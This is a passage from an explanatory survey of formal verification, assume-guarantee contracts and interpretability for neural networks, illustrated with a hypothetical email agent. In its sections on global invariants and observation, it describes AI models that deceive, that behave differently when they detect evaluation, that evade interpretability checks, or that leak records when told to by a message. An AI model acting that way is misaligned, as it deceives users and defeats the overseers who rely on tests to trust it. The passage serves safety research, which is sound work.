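For one property, a direct proof took Reluplex about 31 minutes, while the two steps took seven minutes. But the team first had to strengthen the pattern until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A pattern that fixes nearly the whole layer is fine for a proof but doesn't explain much. For a second property, Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours. No single pattern covered all of A, so the team divided the problem into many pieces and ran them in parallel. The slowest piece took two hours and ten minutes, though some of the gain comes from the parallel computing.

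*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a later version of the tool, which can also use thresholds other than zero. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, it proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The proof covers only the ranges of pixel values and activations that occurred in the training images matching the rule. For the digit 2, the verifier showed that the network could not classify inputs matching the rule as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

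The team also tried the tool on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images to captions, but they checked those rules only on samples and had no proof that they held. One rule was supposed to recognise images that CLIP misclassifies. It was right every time on the images used to learn it but only 36% of the time on new ones, which is a good argument for proving rules rather than relying on samples.

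### Circuits that hold over a whole neighbourhood

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sampled prompts, with average values in the rest of the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace both the sample and the averages with continuous sets. Write f_G(z) for the output of the full network G on input z, and f_C(z | α) for the output of circuit C when the parts outside it have the values α. The circuit is input-robust if

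‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

The set Z consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, for example every image whose pixels are each within ε of those in a given photograph. The values α stay fixed, often at zero, and δ is the tolerance.

The circuit is patching-robust if, for each input x in a chosen list,

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the rest of the network can produce on Z

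This definition helps with a defect in the contract for the IOI circuit, which assumed that the other heads take average values, though they never do in normal use. For any x in Z, the definition covers the values that the rest of the network actually takes on x, so the circuit has to account for the output on x whatever the rest does within the covered range.

A verifier usually checks one network at a time, but these definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a "siamese encoding", which places a copy of the circuit next to the full network and treats the pair as one larger network. For input robustness, both halves read the same input, and the copy replaces the parts outside the circuit with constants. The verifier must then prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network processes some z from Z, while the copy processes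 x using the full network's activations for the parts outside the circuit.

To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing its parts one at a time. In the standard version, a part stays out if the remaining circuit still agrees with the network on sampled inputs. In the verified version, it stays out only if the verifier certifies agreement on all of Z. Hadad and colleagues ran both versions on 100 batches from each of four image datasets, setting everything outside the circuit to zero. The parts were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets.

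| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held on all of Z | Average time, sampled | Average time, verified | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
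| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the verified circuits held on the whole of Z, but only because the method accepts no circuit without a certificate. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. On every dataset, more than half of them failed somewhere in the immediate neighbourhood of the test images, even though they had passed their tests. Fixing this took only about one to three extra parts per circuit, though on MNIST the search took roughly 2,000 times as long.

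The results for patching were similar. The team found circuits by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages, and these circuits held over the full range of values in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and method. The verified search again reached 100%, but on CIFAR-10 it took about an hour and a half per circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also define blocking sets, which are relevant when one behaviour has several circuits. A blocking set is a group of parts that includes at least one part from every faithful circuit. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small evidently do not form one, since the model does almost as well without them. For a company that wants to disable a behaviour, a blocking set is more useful than a circuit, because removing it breaks every faithful circuit. Removing it does not prove that the behaviour has gone, however. The remaining network no longer matches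 the original within δ, but it could still produce some of the outputs the company wanted to prevent.

Blocking sets also give a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit, because the circuit must include at least one part from each set. This reasoning requires that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The requirement can fail, for example when an added part works against the right answer. The team proves that it holds if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching range covers at least the input range, and any mixture of reachable activations also counts as reachable.

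The certificates guarantee only that a circuit agrees with its network. If the network misclassifies a stop sign, a perfectly faithful circuit will misclassify it too. A safety argument therefore also needs a proof about the output, which may be easier to produce for the circuit than for the whole network.

### Verifying a network in pieces

Proofs about whole networks are limited by memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit on image classifiers of increasing depth, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Two leading verifiers handled networks of up to nine residual blocks (groups of a few layers each) but ran out of memory on deeper ones. The paper's program, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive subnetworks and verifies them one at a time.

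The method is almost the same as assume-guarantee reasoning in contract theory. The triple ⟨A, N, G⟩ means that subnetwork N produces an output in G whenever its input is in A. If ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ both hold, then ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩ holds for the two subnetworks in sequence. The condition I is both the guarantee of N₁ and the assumption of N₂.

The hard part is choosing I. A wide condition is easy to prove for N₁ but may be too weak to prove anything about N₂, and a narrow one has the opposite problem. Duong and colleagues illustrate their solution with a small network whose first half ends in two neurons:

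1. The verifier computes a safe but crude range for each neuron, from −5 to 5 for one and from −10 to 10 for the other. This is too wide to prove the final property.
2. CoVeNN runs the first half on sampled inputs and sees values from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the sample is unlikely to include the extremes.
3. It tries something in between, from −3 to 3 and from −5 to 5, and asks the verifier to prove it.
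4. If the proof fails, the verifier still reports the bounds it could establish, here from −4 to 4 and from −7 to 7. With these as the assumption, the second half passes.

If several rounds of this don't produce a proof, CoVeNN returns "unknown". On seven networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing verifiers. The gain comes from networks too large for the other verifiers' memory, and CoVeNN only matches those verifiers on problems they can finish.

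The intermediate conditions are ranges of numbers, so nobody has to know what the two neurons represent, and the proof would be just as good if the ranges corresponded to no human concept. This is slightly awkward for interpretability researchers who hold the view, because it shows that contracts inside a network don't require interpretation. Interpretability could still help by suggesting a better I than sampling does, much as Gopinath and colleagues used their on/off patterns.

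Cutting a network between layers is always legitimate because the layers run in sequence, but dividing it by function is riskier. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask when a classifier can be split into smaller components that each score particular classes. They require the components together to give the same answer as the original on nearly all inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the predicted class. Each component must also be substantially smaller than the original, and no two may overlap too much, because otherwise copies of the whole network would count as a decomposition.

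The focus on boundaries is sensible because two classifiers can have the same accuracy on a test set but draw their boundaries in different places, and an average over easy inputs would hide the difference. Lee and colleagues found that transformers trained to classify text mostly met the standard, while image classifiers often violated it. The result for transformers is encouraging for work on language models, but the ones tested choose from a fixed list of labels instead of generating text. The team also searched for counterexamples among borderline inputs and did not prove that none exist.

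### The email agent's finding as an exhaustive claim

None of these methods can work directly with the conditions in the email model's contract, because "in English" and "contains a customer record" don't define sets that a verifier can describe exactly.

Suppose the company restricts the claim to automated correspondence. It has 20 thread templates and 50 draft templates, and each draft template has one gap for an account number from a list of 100,000. The domain D is every combination of a thread template, a draft template and an account number. A draft counts as containing a customer record if it includes a number from the list. Suppose also that the model reads the finished draft and either writes a flag or does not, whichever has the higher logit, so each decision takes one pass through the network.

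The detection and flagging contracts then take an exact form, for one set of weights:

- **Detection:** for every combination in D, the activations at layer 20 lie in a region R. This region specifies a range for each activation and requires the measurement along the team's direction to be at least some threshold t.
- **Flagging:** for all activations in R, the logit for writing the flag exceeds the logit for leaving it out.

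Together they prove that the model flags every draft in D. The region R has to constrain more than the direction because the later layers also take input from everything else in layer 20, at every token. If R constrained only the direction, the flagging contract would have to hold for any values in the rest of the layer, including values that no email could produce, so it would probably be false.

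This version of D has 100 million combinations. With enough computing time, the company could run the model on all of them and get an exhaustive result without knowing anything about layer 20. If each draft had gaps for two account numbers, there would be ten trillion combinations, and a proof would start to look attractive. The domain in the original contract is far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 8,000-token threads has more than 37,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of these threads are in English, but there are still far too many to list, and no one has an exact rule for identifying them.

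The company can verify the assumption with a short program that checks whether the thread and the draft match the templates, which is much easier than reliably detecting English. But the contract covers little of the company's real mail, because any reply a customer writes in her own words is outside D.

### How far verification had come by 2026

Research in this area has mostly used small image classifiers and numerical neighbourhoods. Applying it to an email agent is difficult both because the agent reads text and because its model is a large transformer.

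The annual competition for verifiers gives a fair idea of the scale at which they work. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Even GPT-2 small has about 124 million, more than 1,600 times as many.

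Parameter counts can be misleading, though. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and image generators that combine convolutional and transformer layers and have up to 68 million. Only five input numbers vary in the generators. A large network can be a reasonable target if the domain has few dimensions, which supports bounding the domain tightly.

Transformers are also hard to verify because attention multiplies activations by one another and passes the results through an exponential function. Fixing which neurons are on makes the calculation linear in a ReLU network, but not in a transformer. Verifiers therefore have to use approximate bounds, which widen from layer to layer.

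For text, it is difficult even to define the neighbourhood. Changing every pixel of a photograph slightly produces another photograph of the same thing, but there is nothing halfway between the tokens "refund" and "invoice". A network converts each token to a list of numbers, and a verifier can examine a small region around that list, but almost every point in the region corresponds to no token. Paraphrases that any reader would consider equivalent may lie far outside the region, so a proof over it misses many inputs that people do send.

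The competition's benchmark for sentence classification shows how verifiers currently handle text. The network has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. A separate system must first convert the sentence into those numbers, and a proof about the classifier does not cover that conversion.

Even a successful proof may not apply exactly to the network that a company runs. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round after each operation, and different software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues report that this made borderline counterexamples hard to judge in the competition. They chose one version of the software as the reference and acknowledge that any verdict on such cases depends on the implementation. For an exhaustive contract, the "exact weights" field should therefore also specify the software and hardware, or the guarantee should include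 a margin larger than any rounding error.

### The proponents' answers

Hadad and colleagues accept that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, but they argue that verifiers are improving fast and that their own method will extend to larger networks as a result. There is evidence that verifiers are improving fast. In *CLIP-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a technique that in some cases removes 96% of the subproblems a verifier has to solve. In the 2026 competition, second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that its team made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If AI systems can write competitive verifiers, progress may speed up, though engineers would then have to trust proofs from programs that AI systems largely wrote.

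Verification is hard to scale because verifiers often split the problem into cases, and in the worst case each additional neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Removing 96% of the subproblems makes the work 25 times smaller, but in that worst case five more neurons would more than cancel the gain. Real networks are much easier to verify than the worst case, which is why verifiers can handle some networks with thousands of neurons. Still, faster verifiers alone are unlikely to close the gap of three orders of magnitude between the transformer benchmark and GPT-2 small.

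Verified parts of a frontier model, each exact on its own domain, would be worth having even if nobody verified the whole model, just as a browser benefits from a verified sandbox. But the sandbox is useful because engineers designed the browser so that untrusted code has to run inside it. A verified subcircuit has no such boundary, so the rest of the network may write the forbidden feature by another route. Ruling that out would require a proof about the larger network.

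Some proponents therefore hope to replace standard attention, which they regard as a design choice, with a mechanism verifiers can handle, such as one that selects a few tokens by a fixed rule and then does linear arithmetic. This seems the most direct response to the technical problem, but it would not help with existing models, and developers would have to accept any loss in performance. Others keep the ordinary architecture and weaken the claim. Work on compact proofs, for example, bounds a model's average accuracy instead of its behaviour on each input.

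Proponents can also point out that an exhaustive guarantee can be used in a proof about a larger system. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt and colleagues (2026) combined a proof about a neural controller with a proof about the whole system that contains it. They believe they are the first to do this in a general-purpose theorem prover, a program similar to Coq. A theorem prover can use a claim that holds "for every input in D" directly as a premise in the next step, whereas a success rate on 200 test drafts would need a different kind of argument.

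Today's tools could verify one small part of the email agent. Suppose the company trains a probe on layer 20 and has the gate use the probe's verdict instead of the model's flag. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so simple algebra gives the largest change in the activations that cannot alter its verdict. The company could then prove that the probe recognises every list of activations within that distance of any of the 200 it recorded. Whether the next customer's draft produces activations within that distance depends on the first 20 layers of the model, which are still too large to verify.

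## The case for global invariants such as the absence of a deceptive goal

Bounding the domain makes a proof possible, but it leaves out the inputs that worry people most. A model with a hidden aim might behave well on every email template the company can list and misbehave only when it has a real chance to benefit. A domain D can include that situation only if someone can describe it. Some researchers therefore want global invariants, which are claims that hold for every input a model could receive.

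In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety requires. He points out that machine learning usually deals with average performance over a distribution of inputs, whereas this claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) calls the ability to check such claims worst-case transparency, which means answering questions such as "does X exist in the model anywhere?" Best-case transparency means picking one part of a model and understanding it, as Wang and colleagues did with the name mover heads. Hubinger argues that safety is mainly a worst-case matter because it requires that no part of the model be dangerous.

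Inspecting a model's weights is attractive because they are finite and available, while the model's possible inputs are practically endless. An engineer can sometimes show that a program never opens a network connection without running it, by reading the source code and finding no instruction that could open one.

### What a system would gain

Written as a contract, a global invariant has as its assumption B, the set of all behaviours, so every environment is legal. When A₁ is B, the composition condition A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ holds for any A and G₂, so nobody has to verify it. The company would need no filter for French threads, and it could give the agent a calendar or let it negotiate with other companies' agents without checking whether the model's contract still applied. Such a contract also refines every contract with the same guarantee and a narrower assumption, so it could replace any of them.

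A few assumptions would remain, such as that the weights have not changed and the hardware computes correctly, but the company controls both. The guarantee would still have to be about something the gate can use, such as a draft or a flag, and "no deceptive goal" does not yet mention either.

### Superposition

The most developed proposal for establishing global invariants is to list all of a model's features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that a complete list would let researchers make claims about every feature, which they call universal quantification. Researchers could then show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, and might also discover problems nobody had thought to test for. Olah, a co-author of the paper, calls the idea "vague, highly speculative" and sees a significant chance that it will fail.

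If each neuron stood for one feature, we could list the features by going through the neurons. Elhage and colleagues report that this is rare in large language models, which they attribute to superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

They demonstrated this with tiny networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to recover the original:

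h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of constants. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap.

Suppose a network stores all five features in directions spaced 72° apart, like the spokes of a wheel. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. If each constant in b is −0.31, the ReLU turns all four readings into zeros, so only the active feature remains, at reduced strength.

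Suppose two features are active together, with one spoke between them. The reading is 0.19 along each active spoke but 0.62 along the spoke between them. After the same correction, both active features read zero and the inactive one reads 0.31. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only one input in 10,000. Such errors therefore add little to the network's average loss, but a worst-case claim has to cover them.

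Superposition makes it hard to compile a list of features because nobody knows how many to expect. Researchers also can't find one feature's direction, remove it, and search for the next in what is left, because the removal can make the remaining features harder to tell apart. For example, when five features are spread evenly around a two-dimensional space, removing one feature's direction collapses the other four onto a single line.

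Rare features are a particular problem because a network can fit in more features when they are rarer. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A feature for an unusual opportunity to deceive could be just as rare, and a search through ordinary text might never find it active.

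Circuits can overlap in the same way. The team trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so it could handle only 20. When the features were rare enough, the network represented more than 40 features.

Researchers could train models without superposition, recover the directions after training, or do both. In the toy networks, a penalty on activations removes superposition but worsens performance. Recovering the directions afterward does not affect performance but requires a difficult search. Elhage and colleagues expected every approach to be very hard for a modern language model. They were encouraged that superposition appears and disappears abruptly in their experiments, which suggests that every model may have some regime without it.

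Even a complete list of features might be too long for people to read. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as neurons for "token X in language Y", so that researchers could reason about a whole family at once. AI systems could also do much of the reading, although he is wary of relying on AI to audit AI.

### From every feature to every input

Suppose researchers complete the list and find nothing deceptive on it. They have a claim about every feature, but the company needs one about every input. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

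- Completeness: the list contains every feature the network uses on any input, including inputs nobody has tried.
- Stable labels: each feature means the same thing on unfamiliar inputs as it did in the examples from which researchers labelled it.
- Necessity: the model cannot produce a deceptive output without a feature or circuit of the kind the researchers looked for.

Suppose an input leads to a deceptive output. Necessity implies that a feature or circuit of the relevant kind was active. Completeness implies that its features are on the list, and they have the right labels because labels are stable. But the researchers checked everything they could describe using the list and found nothing of that kind, so no such input exists.

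Necessity seems the hardest premise to support. A misleading email could result from a feature for what the reader already believes, another for what would please him, and a tendency to leave out awkward details, none of which looks deceptive by itself. Hubinger likewise warns that deception could arise from interactions between parts that researchers understand individually.

The model may also be trying to evade the check. Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model could do this without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts, for example by adopting a policy of rarely thinking about deception. He therefore distinguishes tools that work on ordinary models from tools that work even on deceptive ones, which he expects to be much harder to build. A researcher who has only the first kind cannot tell whether they are good enough for the model being checked.

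Hubinger instead proposes precursor checking, which means ruling out something simpler that deception requires. For instance, a model that never plans far ahead may be unable to play along in training for the sake of a later reward. Researchers would have to check for the precursor before any deception developed, and the precursor would have to be necessary for deception. Hubinger admits that even a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself. Still, long-range planning is a better target than deception itself, because researchers might be able to define it.

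### Five readings of "no representation of a deceptive goal"

Researchers could mean at least five different things by saying that a model has no representation of a deceptive goal.

| Reading | What researchers must check | What a system designer could infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No probe can decode the concept | Every permitted kind of probe fails at every layer | The model cannot act on the concept, if the permitted probes can read everything that later layers can |
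| No feature carries the concept | A complete and correctly labelled list has no such feature | Little, since several other features could jointly supply the concept |
| No such feature is ever active as the model's own aim | A test that separates aims from topics and roles gives a negative result on every input | The model does not deceive for its own ends, but it may on instruction or out of habit |
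| No such state affects the output | Removing or changing the state never changes the output on any input | The output is the same as it would be without the state |
| Outputs do not vary with whether the model believes someone is observing it | Runs that differ only in signs of observation give the same output | Test results carry over to unobserved use on the same tasks |

Each claim from decoding down to effects on the output is weaker than the one above it, provided that any state of the relevant kind consists of features. A concept that no probe can decode has no feature, a feature that doesn't exist is never active, and a state that never occurs has no effect. The claim about observation neither implies the others nor follows from them, because a model could deceive people in the same way whether or not it believed anyone was watching, and it could behave differently in tests for innocent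 reasons.

The decoding claim is probably false of any model that can recognize when people are being deceptive. Suppose two versions of a story differ only in one early sentence, which says whether a salesman is sincere or a swindler. A reader then asks the model whether the salesman means what he says. If the model answers correctly both times, its activations must differ between the two versions at every layer, because each later layer receives only the activations from earlier ones. The remaining layers therefore decode the difference, even if a simple probe fails to detect it.

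Capable models do seem to have this understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which GPT-4 carried out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. The review also explains that deceiving someone on purpose requires understanding that others can hold false beliefs. The company would want its model to have this knowledge anyway, since its email agent ought to recognise a fraudulent request.

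A concept can be decodable from a layer even though no feature there represents it. Olah gives the example of an image classifier with a feature for dog heads. The layer just before that feature may have detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, but a probe can combine them to predict a dog head very accurately. The claim that a layer has no feature for deceptive behaviour could therefore be true even if its activations contain everything needed to form a deceptive plan. For a whole model the claim is probably false, because a model that represents the world should also represent its unpleasant parts. Elhage and colleagues make this point, and suggest claiming instead that features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain circuits.

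The claim about the model's own aims comes closest to what people usually mean, but it needs a test that can distinguish having an aim from reading about one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such a test is hard to validate. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be carrying out a learned response, as a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A model that deceives in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the clear examples of strategic deception they need to test a detector.

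Shkolnikov (2026) makes a similar point with two coins in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. One coin determines whether a system says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result reads like a plan to cheat and conceal it, but nothing in the system selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. He also distinguishes a preference for misleading someone from the origin of that preference, which could be the prompt, the training data or the model itself.

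Whether a leak comes from the model's own aims or from a message it received matters less to a company worried about its records than it does in this debate. As Shkolnikov remarks, poker-playing computers harmed gamblers long before language models existed. If the email model leaks a record because a stranger's message told it to play a disloyal employee, the contract about its own aims still holds. The word "ever" also turns the contract into a claim about all inputs, which the feature list was meant to avoid.

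The claim about effects on the output avoids some of these difficulties and provides the missing link to the gate. Shkolnikov describes one way to look for such effects. In a simulated stock-trading task, denying a real insider trade protects the model's gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened brings no benefit. A model that favours both falsehoods equally may just be inaccurate, but favouring only the profitable one is some evidence that the benefit of misleading the user influences its answer. In tests on two families of open-weight models, he found cases of deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

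To show that a state has no effect anywhere, researchers would have to do more than disable it and see no change, because a backup could do the same job, as happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues' idea of excluding features from circuits could in principle cover every input at once, because it concerns how the network's parts connect. But attention patterns change with the input, so a claim that a feature is excluded would have to hold for every pattern the model could produce.

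### Why observation requires pairs of runs

A designer has good reason to want the claim about observation, even though it doesn't mention deception. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), evaluations are the main evidence in safety cases across the AI industry. A model that detects an evaluation may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Either way, the results would be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

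Suppose the email model handles one fixed task, a draft that contains a customer record. Each run records only whether the thread contains signs of a test and whether the model flags the draft. Consider three models:

| Model | Signs of a test | No signs of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | flag | flag |
| Never | no flag | no flag |
| Wary | flag | no flag |

Always and Never satisfy the claim, and Wary violates it. An ordinary contract would need a set G of permitted runs that includes every run of Always and Never but excludes at least one run of Wary. No such set exists, because each run of Wary is also a run of Always or Never. Detecting the violation requires comparing Wary's two runs.

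Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed the general theory of such requirements. Where an ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, in effect a list of permitted systems, and a system M satisfies it when M ∈ H. Their leading example is noninterference, a security policy under which commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can see. In the email model, signs of observation play the part of the secret commands:

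for all runs r and r′ of M, if task(r) = task(r′), then flag(r) = flag(r′)

A claim about an average over many runs is also a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on mean response time across all of a system's executions. The 87% score for the IOI circuit is the same kind of claim, so a single run can't show whether it holds.

Comparing runs takes more work than checking them one at a time, but it does not necessarily require new tools. The formula above is a "2-safety" hyperproperty, because two runs are enough to show any violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking such a claim about M is equivalent to checking an ordinary property of two copies of M side by side. Here, both copies would receive the same task with different signs of observation, and a verifier would look for a case in which their flags differ. Hadad and colleagues used a similar arrangement,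 called a siamese encoding, to compare a circuit with its network.

Replacing one component with another also needs more care. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit shows only behaviours that the original could show, but it leaks the secret every time. Claims that finitely many runs can refute, such as the formula for flags, still hold when a replacement restricts the possible behaviours in this way. Since a language model usually samples its words at random, it is safer to apply the formula to the logit for the flag, which the prompt and weights determine, than to the range of words the model might write.

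Researchers must also define "the same task" by deciding which differences between prompts are signs of observation and which change the task. The prompts have to differ somehow, because a model that always responds identically to a given prompt can't form different beliefs about observation from identical prompts. A good assistant should respond differently if a thread contains the sentence "this is a test message, please ignore it", so the guarantee should cover only the flag and leave the wording of the draft free.

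### Hypercontracts

Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, extend assume-guarantee contracts to requirements of this kind. A hypercontract is a pair

C = (𝓔, 𝓢)

where 𝓔 is a set of permitted environments and 𝓢 is a set of permitted complete systems. A component M implements C if, for every environment E in 𝓔, the combination of M and E belongs to 𝓢. Ordinary contracts are a special case in which someone can judge the complete system one run at a time. Refinement works in the same two directions as before.

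For the email model, let 𝓢 contain every system in which all runs on the same task give the same flag. Suppose 𝓔 contains only the company's test laboratory, where every thread has signs of a test. Wary combined with the laboratory has only one run on the fixed task, with a flag, so no two runs can differ and Wary implements the hypercontract. Now suppose 𝓔 also contains an ordinary mail system that sends threads both with and without signs of a test. Wary combined with the mail system has two runs on the same task with different flags, so it no longer implements the hypercontract.

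For a global invariant, 𝓔 contains every environment. Incer and colleagues make the same choice for some of the parts in their example, a digital circuit whose output must not reveal a secret input to unprivileged users. They also define composition, although a system can violate an information-flow property that each of its parts satisfies.

Never still implements the email hypercontract, so the designer needs a second contract about how the model behaves in tests. If the model flagged every draft with a customer record in the company's tests, and its flags never depend on signs of observation, it will flag the same drafts when no one is watching. This doesn't hold for drafts the company never tested.

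Interpretability could support the hypercontract by showing that information about observation never reaches the part of the network that produces the flag. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states that the difference between a model's behaviour in evaluation and in deployment is limited by how much its decision-relevant activations reveal about which situation it is in, and is zero if they reveal nothing.

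Current models are not in that position. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six open-weight models it covers, a linear boundary in the activations of some layers separates evaluations from other use. The models' outputs only partly express this awareness. Santos-Grueiro tried to train the information away and reduced the unwanted behaviour, but in models with a planted trigger, probes could often still detect the situation afterward. He also cautions that a failed probe does not prove the information is gone. A model can evidently carry information about observation and barely use it, so researchers would have a better chance of showing that the flag does not depend on this information than of showing that the model lacks it.

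## The case for contracts that hold with a stated probability

Exact proofs cover only narrow domains, and nobody can yet establish the premises behind a global invariant. Some researchers conclude that any useful guarantee about a large model will have exceptions, so the contract should state how often they occur. Other branches of engineering already do this. For example, brake sensor suppliers quote a failure rate that car makers don't expect to be zero.

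For the email agent, such a contract might guarantee that the model flags at least 99.9% of the drafts that contain a customer record. Because it allows exceptions, the contract has to name a distribution, such as last year's English threads of up to 8,000 tokens. The company has also tested only a sample of those drafts, so it has to state how confident it is. In symbols, for runs that come from a distribution D, the contract is

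P(G | A) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − α

where ε is the tolerated failure rate and α is the chance that an unlucky sample made the estimate too favourable.

Unlike the average score for the IOI circuit, this form places every run either inside or outside G and limits the share outside. But the company can't tell from one leaked record alone whether the model's supplier broke the contract.

### Joining three layers

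*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest proposal for building agents from such contracts. Its example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms, bring water if needed, and leave resting residents alone. A "user" layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. An "operational" layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified to act in the current conditions, and might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A "functional" layer controls the robot's movements, for instance by limiting the force of its arm. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

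Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers because the information for the three checks becomes available at different times. The functional layer has no obvious counterpart in an email agent, which has no arm, but the arithmetic works for any number of parts.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three layers meet their guarantees. If the company knows nothing about how their failures are related, it can use the worst case:

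P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each layer fails 1% of the time, the failures affect at most 3% of runs, so all three guarantees hold at least 97% of the time. The alternative is the chain rule:

P(all three hold) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a layer meets its guarantee when all earlier layers have met theirs. Three factors of 0.99 multiply to about 97.0%.

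Neither formula assumes that the layers fail independently. The results are close because failures are rare, and they differ more when the layers are less reliable. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, for which the worst case is 77%. If the later layers do better on plans that have passed the earlier checks, with conditional probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 85.7%. Multiplying the three original probabilities gives 78.7%, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

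The same rule applies inside the model. Suppose the interpretability team finds that the layer-20 direction is active on 99.9% of drafts with customer records, and that when the direction is active on such a draft, the model flags it 99.9% of the time. The model then flags at least 99.8% of drafts with records. The team has to measure the second rate on drafts where the direction became active by itself, because patching it in produces runs that the distribution doesn't contain. Uncertainty also accumulates, so if each estimate has a 5% chance of being too favourable, there is up to a 10% chance that at least one of them is.

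Bensalem and colleagues accept that exact guarantees are better where engineers can get them. They think such guarantees are impossible for a whole agent system, partly because a language model can respond differently to the same instruction and partly because sensors and surroundings are uncertain. The first reason is weak for the email agent, since the company could have the model always choose the token with the highest score. A more serious obstacle is that no one can define the set of emails that customers will write.

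### Parts that fail together

Another form of probabilistic contract comes from a framework called Agent Behavioral Contracts, which Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state in full. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract if, once the preconditions hold, each of these has a probability of at least p:

- The agent breaks no hard constraint during the session.
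- Whenever the share of soft constraints it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, the share recovers to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the company has ten style rules, with δ = 0.2 and k = 3. The agent may break five of them at once if it returns to breaking no more than two within three steps. No agent can recover a leaked record, so the ban on leaks has to be a hard constraint.

The definition makes δ a tolerance for deviation, although Bensalem and colleagues describe it as setting a confidence level. The three numbers therefore include no confidence level, and they don't specify a distribution either. Bhardwaj and colleagues supply both in a separate certificate.

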